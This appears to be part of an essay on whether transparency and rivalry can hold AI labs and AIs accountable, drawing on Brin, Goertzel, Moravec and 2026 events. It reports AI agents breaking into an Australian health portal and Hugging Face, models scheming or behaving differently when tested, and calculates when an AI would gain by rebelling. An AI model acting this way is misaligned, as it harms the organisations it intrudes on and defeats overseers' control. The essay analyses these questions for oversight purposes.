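The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Goertzel and Pitt mostly ask whether one country could hide a project from others, while Hibbard has governments looking for private builders. A government might be good at finding a company's secret laboratory and equally good at hiding its own. Finding the building is also not enough. From outside, a large data centre training an AGI may look much like one doing something harmless, and even experts had no agreed test for telling narrow AI from AGI.

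Hibbard's 2023 proposal gets around some of this by making builders come forward. Any AI that communicates with the public over the internet would have to be completely transparent or lose its access. Its owners would have to publish its source code, design documents and training procedures, along with the goals and instructions they give it. A single country could not enforce this worldwide, but it could block undisclosed systems from reaching people on its own territory, much as China blocks content it dislikes. He hoped that if the democracies did this, the prospect of access to their citizens would persuade other countries to join.

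Unlike many calls for openness, the proposal includes a penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. But it covers only AIs that talk to the public, and Brin was worried about secret projects. A laboratory could train an AGI and use it internally for years without triggering the rule.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel interviewed Brin on sousveillance for *H+ Magazine* in May 2011. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *David Brin talks sousveillance* (2011), Brin predicts that people will "eagerly and fiercely zoom in" on anyone who might be scheming, cheating or pursuing a harmful delusion. They would do it for their own sakes, and would behave well themselves because others would catch them if they didn't. A secret AGI project would be an obvious target for this scrutiny. Goertzel later wrote an article about sousveillance exposing abuses of power, and Brin (2014) recommended it on his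 blog.

Four months after the interview, the same magazine published Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), which relies on a very different kind of watching. It proposes building an AGI to protect people from their own technology while they work out how to create something better. The AGI would be smarter than humans by roughly as much as humans are smarter than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large number of robots. Its fixed goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

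He starts from the same difficulty that he and Pitt described a few months later: nobody can halt technology, small groups can do more and more damage with it, and humans will become less and less able to monitor what others are developing. Here he concludes that a machine should do the monitoring, whereas the paper with Pitt favors open development to improve the odds of a good outcome. He assumes that such a machine would be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while improving itself without limit.

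When some critics told him the surveillance would be too hard to set up, he cited *The Transparent Society* for its forecast that before long "we'll all be able to see everything everyone else is doing". That forecast describes Brin's second city, where anyone can look through any camera. The Nanny, as sketched, needs only the cameras and gives ordinary people no way to watch in return, so it is closer to Brin's first city, with a machine at police headquarters.

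Goertzel's design does give people some protection. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. But the Nanny would decide what the majority would oppose and whether a criticism was thoughtful, and nobody could penalise it for ignoring a critic. Brin's 2009 argument that every mind deceives itself and needs critics it can't silence therefore applies to this design. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the possibility that someone spots a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny starts work, when people can no longer undo the mistake.

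Goertzel has a better answer to the worry that power would corrupt a Nanny AI. He says that power corrupts because of human psychology, and an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. This may be right, but it makes safety depend entirely on getting the goals right in advance, which he and Pitt thought nobody could guarantee. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If so, the Nanny loses its main advantage over Yudkowsky's plan.

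Goertzel considers the risk that the developers of an AI Nanny might secretly program it to obey only them. He replies that others who suspected this would probably capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the danger. The public could then watch the builders until the Nanny took over, but after that would have to trust it. Goertzel calls the idea of a Nanny odious and compares it with government, which he also considers odious but necessary. One reader of the article replied that abundance and worldwide sousveillance had better prospects than a race to build the first Nanny.

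Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford, considered surveillance by people instead. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Enlightened surveillance?*, he lists possible benefits of constant surveillance, including making it harder for a lone individual to cause a disaster with engineered bacteria or a dangerous AI. He says surveillance may be the only way to deal with such threats. He also asks what would happen "if we watched the watchers". He argues that officials who tried to hide would leave obvious holes in the recordings, and that software could deduce much of what was missing. In a follow-up for the Centre, *How to get positive surveillance*, he describes the argument as somewhat in the vein of Brin's. In his scenario people could still watch the watchers, which would not be possible under the Nanny. He told critics, though, that he was listing advantages and not advocating total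 surveillance.

The amount of surveillance needed depends on how small a project could build a dangerous AGI. If it takes the resources Hibbard expected, inspectors could concentrate on a few large computing centres and leave private homes alone, and the public could watch the inspectors. If one person with ordinary equipment could do it, the authorities would have to watch nearly everyone. Schneier's objection would then apply even if everyone could watch the authorities too, because the authorities can do far more with what they see than the public can.

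## Can outsiders and rivals hold an AI laboratory to account?

The public knows who runs OpenAI and Anthropic and uses their models every day. It is harder to learn what happens inside such companies and to hold them accountable for serious mistakes. Brin's evidence that exposure works comes from politicians, police officers and tycoons. AGI builders differ from such people in at least four ways that could make exposure less effective.

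### How AGI builders differ from earlier elites

Exposure usually follows an offence, which is good enough when a society can survive the first one. But a bad enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to hold an inquiry. Schneier made a version of this objection in his 2023 talk.

The best reply is that large failures tend to follow smaller ones, and exposing a small one can shame a company into fixing the cause. Something like this happened in 2026. In June an OpenAI model got into an Australian government website, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the July attack led OpenAI to search its older records for other victims. It then cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and expanded its monitoring. But the reply works only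 if AI becomes dangerous gradually and somebody notices the small failures quickly, and nobody noticed the Australian one for weeks.

Inspecting an AI laboratory may also reveal less than inspecting a company's accounts. Accountants keep books so that other accountants can follow them. A trained AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and its developers can't tell what it will do by reading them. Outsiders could therefore have the same access as the builders and still miss what matters. This is an inference, but evaluators have run into related problems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI which showed that a model's awareness of being tested or overseen affects its behaviour, so a model may behave differently during an inspection.

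Even ordinary internal data can be hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. The company's benchmark scores, however, were rising only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, so both may be right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain.

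Still, outsiders can learn a lot without understanding the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An inspector can ask whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses a model, and what staff do when they see something worrying. The Australian breach involved an experimental model with access to the live internet and without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. An inspector could have objected to this without examining the model's internals.

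A third worry is that rival laboratories may not expose each other's mistakes. In one of Brin's arenas, a contestant gains by doing so. AI laboratories compete hard for customers, but they may all want to move fast and keep inspectors away. A laboratory that exposed a rival's runaway agents would also invite questions about its own. Anthropic was in this position in 2026, because its models too had got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. Rivals may stay quiet for this reason, though this is an inference. Critics in a CNBC report, which appears as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), similarly complain that the AI companies and their infrastructure partners are writing the rules, and compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

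Rivalry can also increase scrutiny. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside his company, Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. A company that looks careless beside its main competitor may lose customers and staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. However, supporting a voluntary slowdown commits a company to little, and in none of these cases did a laboratory uncover something that a rival wanted to hide.

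The remaining difference is that software work leaves few traces outside the building, which is one reason Goertzel and Pitt expected a ban on AGI to fail. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since made a similar point about the whole industry. He wrote that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge how fast AI is advancing because most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

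METR's study illustrates how much outsiders can miss. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal models rule this out.

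But software leaves plenty of traces inside the company. An AI agent's commands usually end up in a log, while two officials who agree a corrupt deal over lunch may leave no record. OpenAI found the Australian breach by going back over billions of its training and evaluation runs. An outsider with access to such logs could know more about a laboratory than any reporter ever knew about a tycoon. The company decides whether outsiders get that access, unless a law requires it.

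### What companies disclose, and what rivals can test

Outsiders can start with what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University project, gives companies points for disclosing particular facts about their models. One point depends on whether a company names the program that collects web pages for training and explains how site owners can block it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* names GPTBot and says that owners can block it through a standard file on their site or by blocking its internet addresses. Such points help people compare companies, but they can't reveal a failure that a company hasn't noticed or doesn't want to mention.

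A rival can look for such failures itself. In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published their results on the same day in August (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*; OpenAI, 2025). They tested only models already on sale, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Among other things, Anthropic tested for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight.

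The exercise found flaws on both sides. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which are designed to reason at length before answering, resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). These models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's conversational model GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable. The companies also used 13 scenarios, built by Apollo Research, that gave the models conflicting goals and opportunities to deceive. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that scheming rates averaged below 25 percent, and that both the highest and the lowest rates came from reasoning models. So a model that resisted jailbreaks well could still do badly on deception.

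This is the closest example of Brin's picture of rivals checking each other, and it brought the benefit he would predict. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team could explore every useful test, which recalls Brin's comparison of citizens to immune cells that are each alert to something different. But the resemblance is only partial, because each company had agreed to the tests in advance and neither risked much more than embarrassment. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the reports did not cover its newest model.

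Tests of this kind would also have missed the worst incidents of 2026. The model that got into the Australian website was an internal experiment that OpenAI never meant to release. Apollo Research says the Hugging Face attack also arose well before outsiders usually test a model. A rival that sees only finished models can't find a problem that occurs during training, and a company is unlikely to show a competitor its unfinished models.

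### The Medicare breach

The Australian incident is useful because its timing is unusually well documented. During an internal exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to find out from published statistics how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it discovered a way to run commands without a password on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and wrote some of its own.

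| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the national cyber security centre | 89 |
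| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 98 |

Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI discovered the breach itself, in the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Australian government systems had failed to detect it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). No rival or journalist had found it either, and it might still be unknown if OpenAI had not looked for it.

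OpenAI then took about four weeks to tell the victim. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the notice to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples that did not include the Australian case. Under the framework, incidents that affect other organisations go on a slower track.

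The company's account also changed. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys. In its public statement at the end of September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The most likely explanation is that further investigation turned up more, but the first account a victim receives may be wrong in ways the victim can't easily check.

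Once the breach was public, consequences followed quickly. Albanese complained to Altman directly. OpenAI apologised within days. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences, and its chief strategy officer agreed to appear before a Senate committee on 6 October. The government set up a taskforce, began to examine whether anyone had committed a crime, and now plans an AI safety law for 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general said were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". So politicians and courts, two of the arenas Brin relies on, were willing to act, but detection was the weakest part of the process.

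Parliament also exposed the government's own conduct. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of correspondence. They show that the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Gallagher admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day. This is a small example of reciprocal transparency, since the officials investigating OpenAI had to show their own records too.

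Much of the anger in this case was about OpenAI's delay and the mailbox it sent its report to, which gives other companies a reason to report sooner and more directly. But the case also gives them a reason not to search their logs, because a company that never searched would have had nothing to report and faced no scandal. Punishing late disclosure works best when companies also have a duty to search their logs. The Australian government's review is considering what companies should have to report.

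### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An evaluator working inside a company could search its logs directly, but until autumn 2026 outside evaluators had much less access. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it could use the model remotely for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), says that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers depended on its goodwill.

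Amodei's pledge of 12 September was meant to change this, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Later that month several large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, committing to work with independent auditors.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The following details come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public what kind of material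 it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody with large commercial ties to a laboratory should do this job. Hibbard worried about auditors who end up serving the industry they audit, and a firm that sells jointly with the client it evaluates is an obvious case.

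The study of Anthropic's research speed, which McCandlish says began before the new programme and was separate from it, shows what good access can achieve. METR saw internal data and interviewed staff, then publicly disagreed with the company. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rivals and reporters could not have raised this concern from public information.

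But readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this was a drawback, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and increase the danger. This is the case of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral again, with Dr. Good deciding for herself which facts are too dangerous to publish. McCandlish may well be right, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could make the same argument. METR is free to say how far its conclusions rest on the hidden evidence, which is a partial remedy.

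OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people there for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

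These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This restriction is awkward because an internal model caused the Australian breach. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

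Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that they can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR that assessors may ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR report, published by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

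Employees often know where a laboratory's problems are. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If so, evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever their contracts allow.

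By early December both companies had begun to let evaluators in, but METR does not appear to have published any findings from its new position inside Anthropic. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were only due to start that month, and Apollo's four months will run until at least March 2027. The evaluators can publish criticism, but they can't fine a laboratory or stop a training run, so any penalty must come from a court, a regulator or customers who read the reports.

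## Would AIs have a reason to hold one another to account?

Brin expects other AIs to do much of the watching, because people won't be able to follow what the most capable machines are doing. This could fail if AIs have no interest in checking one another. It could also fail if they check one another carefully but still treat humans badly, much as a gang can enforce honesty among its members while robbing everyone else.

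### Brin's essay of 2009

The IEET's version of the August 2009 essay begins by comparing the creation of AIs to parenthood. Every generation makes new beings that start helpless and often grow stronger and cleverer than their parents. Some turn out better than their ancestors and others much worse, and humanity has survived this, though painfully. Brin thinks the world can't risk such mixed results with AIs, which people are designing almost from scratch and which may help to design their own successors.

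Brin expects AIs to deceive themselves, as people do. He thinks six thousand years of history show self-deception more clearly than any other human trait, and that leaders are prone to it too.

Brin argues that no mind can rid itself of all its errors. Plato, the Buddha and other sages recognised the problem, but each offered his own method of right thinking, and their followers wrongly believed it had freed them from error. Brin accepts that logic and habitual self-doubt might halve a mind's errors or even cut them to a hundredth, and he would teach AIs to say "I might be mistaken", as good scientists learn to do. But some errors would remain, and the mind that made them would have trouble noticing them.

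Other minds can notice them, and Brin's arenas are meant to make that happen. He credits the Enlightenment with developing these arenas, and adds that cooperation, generosity and ideals matter too.

Brin concludes that humans should hope for a great variety of powerful AIs arguing under civil rules. Their rivalry would expose mistakes and stop one machine, or a small group of them, from ruling alone. People would not understand most of these arguments, but he points out that most citizens already don't understand disputes about science or finance, and are reassured by watching experts and leaders challenge one another.

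The last step in Brin's argument is to give AIs a stake: if they feel they belong to a civilization that counts them as human, they may help expose delusions, especially one another's. This is his "real reason" for AI rights. Others would grant rights to keep AIs from rebelling, or because they think humans would owe them rights. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people would probably have stronger duties to AIs they had created than to human strangers, similar to a parent's duties to a child. Brin's reason could hold even if AIs had no moral claim on anyone.

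The argument works best for errors of fact, but many of the harms that people fear from AI don't require a false belief. Suppose an AI wants as much computing power as possible and correctly predicts that it will get more by taking over the power stations that supply a city. A rival that checked this prediction would find no mistake to point out. Peer review among human scientists has the same limit, since it can remove the errors from a paper on nerve gas without making the author any less willing to use the gas. To stop the AI, its rivals would have to threaten something it wants. Brin's arenas do include penalties, so his scheme could still work, but only if the rivals have a motive to penalise an AI for harming humans.

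### Moravec's law-abiding companies

The comparison of AIs to children is older than Brin's essay. In passages from *Mind Children* collected by organism.earth, Moravec compares the machines of the 1980s to newborns that need parental care, and predicts that within a century they will become as complex as people and then surpass them. But in his version the human race ends up "usurped by its own artificial progeny". *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes how people might join the machines instead. A robot surgeon would scan a person's brain layer by layer, simulate each layer on a computer, and remove the original tissue once the simulation behaved identically. In these writings, humans share in the machines' success mainly by becoming machines.

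Moravec later described how ordinary humans might stay safe. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), fully automated companies do nearly all the work by about 2050. The law already lets companies own property and make contracts, and lets courts fine or dissolve them. Humans would keep the vote and deny it to robots, so they could tax the companies and live on the proceeds. The companies would earn most of their income from choosy human customers. Their makers would also write something like the whole body of corporate law, including human rights, into the simple modules that set the goals of each company's planning systems. Moravec thought such a company would have no desire to cheat, though it might interpret the laws creatively until people had adjusted them.

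An accident or a malicious person could still produce a rogue company, so Moravec wanted "police" clauses in every company's software. These would lead the law-abiding companies to suppress a rogue one together, by refusing it services or even by force. He proposed this mutual accountability among AIs sixteen years before Brin's essay. But his companies would act because someone had built the duty into them, whether or not they felt any loyalty to civilization.

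The journalist Charles Platt questioned Moravec about this for a 1995 *Wired* article. Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to fix failures of the first, so the system still seemed unstable. Moravec agreed, "It is unstable," and said everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws.

Moravec's plan gives AIs a reason to check one another and gives humans a way to benefit, since humans are the voters, the customers and the holders of legal rights. The plan looks less secure given his prediction that companies would try to win customers by building detailed models of human psychology and steering people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". A company that could steer its customers this way could probably steer voters too, and might then set its own taxes.

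### Whether an AI would want to belong

Brin's plan, unlike Moravec's, relies on AIs responding to an invitation. Michael Anissimov, who wrote about AI risk on his blog Accelerating Future, thought this treated AIs too much like people. In a reply that the Foresight Institute quoted, he argued that a huge range of possible minds might not care at all about being invited to join a society. Humans care because their ancestors lived in social groups for millions of years, and the mental machinery behind this is complicated. He expected no AI to have it without "intense study and programming".

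Most people want the approval of those around them and suffer when colleagues shun them, even if it costs them no money. People easily forget that this is a fact about one kind of animal. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, similarly argues that every intelligence people have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence. If Anissimov is right, Brin's invitation will work only on AIs whose builders have already given them a social motive. Doing that reliably is part of the Friendly AI project, which Brin's approach was supposed to make less necessary.

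J. Storrs Hall almost certainly wrote the unsigned Foresight post that quoted Anissimov. Its writer says he made the same point as Brin in a book of his own, and Hall, who wrote for Foresight's blog Nanodot, had published *Beyond AI*, a book about giving machines a conscience. The writer accepted what Anissimov said about AIs' motives but doubted that it made much difference. He argued that AIs don't need to be grateful for the invitation, because the advantages of belonging to civilization are so great that "they will have no other rational choice".

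An AI that wants only to prove theorems would still need chips, electricity and repairs, and it could buy them far more cheaply than it could build its own mines and factories. It would therefore have a reason to pay its bills, and to want courts that punish suppliers who take its money and deliver nothing, even if it cared about no one. Since almost every goal requires resources, the same reasoning would apply to many of the strange minds Anissimov was thinking of.

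Hall's reply explains why an AI would want *other* AIs held to account. It explains less well why the AI would accept scrutiny of its own conduct, or investigate a supplier that was cheating somebody else. Every AI would benefit from honest markets but would prefer to leave the policing to others. Brin's later proposal to reward AIs for reporting misconduct is meant to deal with this. The reply also doesn't explain why AIs would want humans protected, because the theorem-prover's suppliers could all be machines.

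Hall's other writings consider morality as well as self-interest. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall* describes *Beyond AI* as concerned with the desirability of giving advanced AIs a moral sense. In his 2006 essay *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* Hall compared AIs that modify themselves to children. Genes carry no information about whether a child will grow up amid inner-city anarchy or in a strict Victorian town, so a child's mind has to adapt to the morals it encounters. If AIs learned morals this way, a civilization with honest courts would tend to produce AIs that supported them. But evolution gave children this capacity, and someone would have to build it into an AI, which brings the argument back to Anissimov.

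Builders can try to give AIs human-like social motives, and the title of *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives* suggests that the idea is still current. Keith Henson, who forwarded Drexler's article to a mailing list, had tried it in fiction. He gave the AI in his story *The Clinic Seed* a few human motives, mainly a wish for the good opinion of humans and other AIs, and asked the list how that could go wrong. An AI might win people's good opinion by hiding its mistakes, as humans often do. This motive is still better than a wish for the approval of AIs alone, which might make a machine scrupulous toward other AIs and indifferent to everyone else.

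### Whether civil rules assume what they should produce

Brin imagines AIs that compete vigorously but politely. Some of the essay's early readers argued that this assumes Brin's conclusion, because an AI that never uses force against its rivals already has part of the good character that rivalry is supposed to make unnecessary. If nobody knows how to build such an AI, several powerful, competing AIs might fight each other.

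The objection is fair but weaker than it seems. People often obey rules because they fear the consequences, as when a driver slows down near a speed camera. Hall's theorem-prover keeps its contracts so that it can sign more. "Don't attack another AI" is also a much simpler rule than "care about humans", and an AI under attack has a strong reason to complain. Brin may therefore need only a small part of what Yudkowsky wanted. But fear works only if somebody is strong enough to punish the attacker, so civil rules depend on rough parity of power unless builders write the rules into the AIs, as Moravec proposed.

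Another early reader asked how Brin got from AIs that correct one another to AIs that care about humans. Brin writes that reciprocal accountability may preserve civilization's central insight, and that "thus" our godlike grandchildren may still care about us, but he doesn't explain why the second claim follows from the first. The most charitable reading is that AIs would value humans as critics. Brin does say that the wisest AIs will put up with human voters, however exasperating, because even the wisest can be wrong.

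The value of criticism gives AIs a reason to listen to one another, but a much weaker reason to look after humans. On most subjects, a very capable AI would learn more from another AI than from a person. People do know some things better than any machine could, such as what they want and whether a new medicine makes them feel ill, but this information is useful only to an AI that already cares about people's wellbeing or sells them something.

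A further worry was that an AI convinced of its own goodness might destroy any rival that disagreed with it, seeing the rival as a danger to the people it was protecting. Brin's lesson in self-doubt is a sensible remedy, since an AI that takes seriously that it might be wrong has a reason to keep its critics alive. But an AI would have to learn that lesson and retain it while improving itself, so the remedy again depends on how people build and train the AI.

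One reader doubted that people understand their own checks and balances well enough to copy them for AIs. He complained that Americans revere democracy but have never gathered the evidence needed to judge where it works and why. He also pointed out that competition in American politics quickly shrinks to two parties, and that two AIs would be too few.

Brin overstated how little people know about the way an arena's rules affect the number of contestants that survive. Political scientists have compared democracies for decades and have an explanation for two-party systems. Where each district elects a single winner, many voters avoid small parties because they expect to waste their votes, and countries with proportional representation usually have more parties. But political scientists learned this from many elections in many countries, and the designers of rules for AIs may not get many attempts.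 Brin's own example of the Latin American republics suggests that copying rules into a new setting is unreliable even when all the participants are human. His essay also assumes that builders will share the Enlightenment's respect for open criticism, but a government that jails its critics may also build AIs.

### An AI that gains more by leaving

Hall's claim that AIs will have no other rational choice depends on what the alternatives are worth. Suppose an AI expects to control 100 units of resources if it keeps obeying the rules, 1,000 if it breaks away and succeeds, and none if the others stop it. An AI that cared only about its average result would break away if its chance of success were above 10 percent. If success would bring 100,000 units, it would break away at any chance above 0.1 percent. To prevent this, civilization would have to stop almost every attempt or greatly increase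 what AIs receive for staying.

An AI that dislikes risk is easier to satisfy. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives*, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, claims that such an AI would almost never plot a takeover. The comment mentions constant absolute risk aversion, which means that someone's reluctance to take a given gamble doesn't change as they get richer. For example, suppose the value of x units is 1 − e^(−x/50). Then 100 units are worth about 0.86, and both 1,000 and 100,000 are worth almost exactly 1. An AI that already had 100 units would rebel only if its chance of success were more than about 86 percent, however large the prize.

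The commenter adds the condition that the AI must be more confident of cooperation than of a successful rebellion. In the example, suppose the AI thinks there is only an even chance that humans will keep their side of the bargain, and that it will get nothing if they don't. Staying is then worth half as much, and the AI would rebel at a 43 percent chance of success. This argument makes a better case for AI rights than Brin's hope that AIs will feel vested, because an AI with secure property and enforceable contracts can count on the 100 units and would rebel only at much better odds.

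But even perfect trust raises the threshold to only 86 percent, and an AI that became capable enough to be 95 percent sure of success would still leave. The builders would also have to give the AI this aversion to risk and make sure it lasted, so Anissimov's objection applies here too.

Moravec worried that people might turn themselves into machines of unlimited power and trample the planet, perhaps by accident. He proposed allowing people to exceed fixed limits if they gave up their legal standing as humans, along with the vote, police protection, a subsidised income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money for a comfortable homestead in space and complete freedom there. Someone with that offer has less reason to rebel, and the same terms could be extended to an ambitious AI.

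The offer protects the people left behind only while the emigrants stay away. Those who leave no longer answer to anybody, and Moravec called freely growing superintelligence too dangerous for Earth. He suggested that the police clauses might have to expand into a planetary defence. Companies still limited by law would then have to defend Earth against something with no limits on its growth.

An AI can also use the threat of leaving without carrying it out. Moravec expected the human "tribes" of the future to learn to tax modestly, since companies would move away from any tribe that taxed them too heavily. He saw this as a healthy discipline, like the one hunters faced when they killed too much game. But even law-abiding AIs could use the same threat to bargain down what they paid to humans, and their bargaining position would improve as they came to need less from humans.

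### A society that is fair only to its members

Now suppose that no AI leaves. They all keep their contracts, expose frauds and punish cheats, but their rules protect only AIs. They buy up farmland for data centres until many people can't afford food. Every sale is honest, so no AI has a complaint against another. Brin's mechanism would work perfectly among the AIs but wouldn't stop people from starving.

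Hall's argument doesn't rule this out, because the advantages of civilization don't have to come from humans. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* imagines a company that makes mining robots out of steel and a mining company that uses the robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other indefinitely without a human customer. In such an economy, Moravec's companies would no longer need to please people to survive, and only his built-in laws and the human vote would still protect them.

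The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* later put a version of the same hope in more general terms. It describes civilization as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, because it increasingly favours voluntary dealings that leave each participant better off by their own standards. It suggests bringing new AIs into this system rather than building one all-powerful AI that shares human values. Mutual benefit gives AIs a good reason to trade with humans who have something to sell, but a deal that benefits both parties can still harm a third. The steel company and the robot company both gain from their trade, but a village downstream of the mine may lose its water.

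Under the constitution that Brin praises, checks and balances among slaveholders did not protect the people they treated as property. The United States Constitution took effect in 1789, and slavery remained legal in parts of the country until 1865. During those years slaveholders ran against one another for office, attacked one another in newspapers and sued one another in court, sometimes over the ownership of people. In most slave states a Black person could not testify against a white one.

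Brin could fairly reply that the arenas helped to end slavery, since abolitionists used newspapers, courts and elections to attack it. But ending it took more than seventy years and a civil war. People shut out of the arenas also needed allies inside them who cared about them or gained by helping them. Humans in a society run by AIs would need such allies too, and Brin's essay gives AIs no particular reason to take that role.

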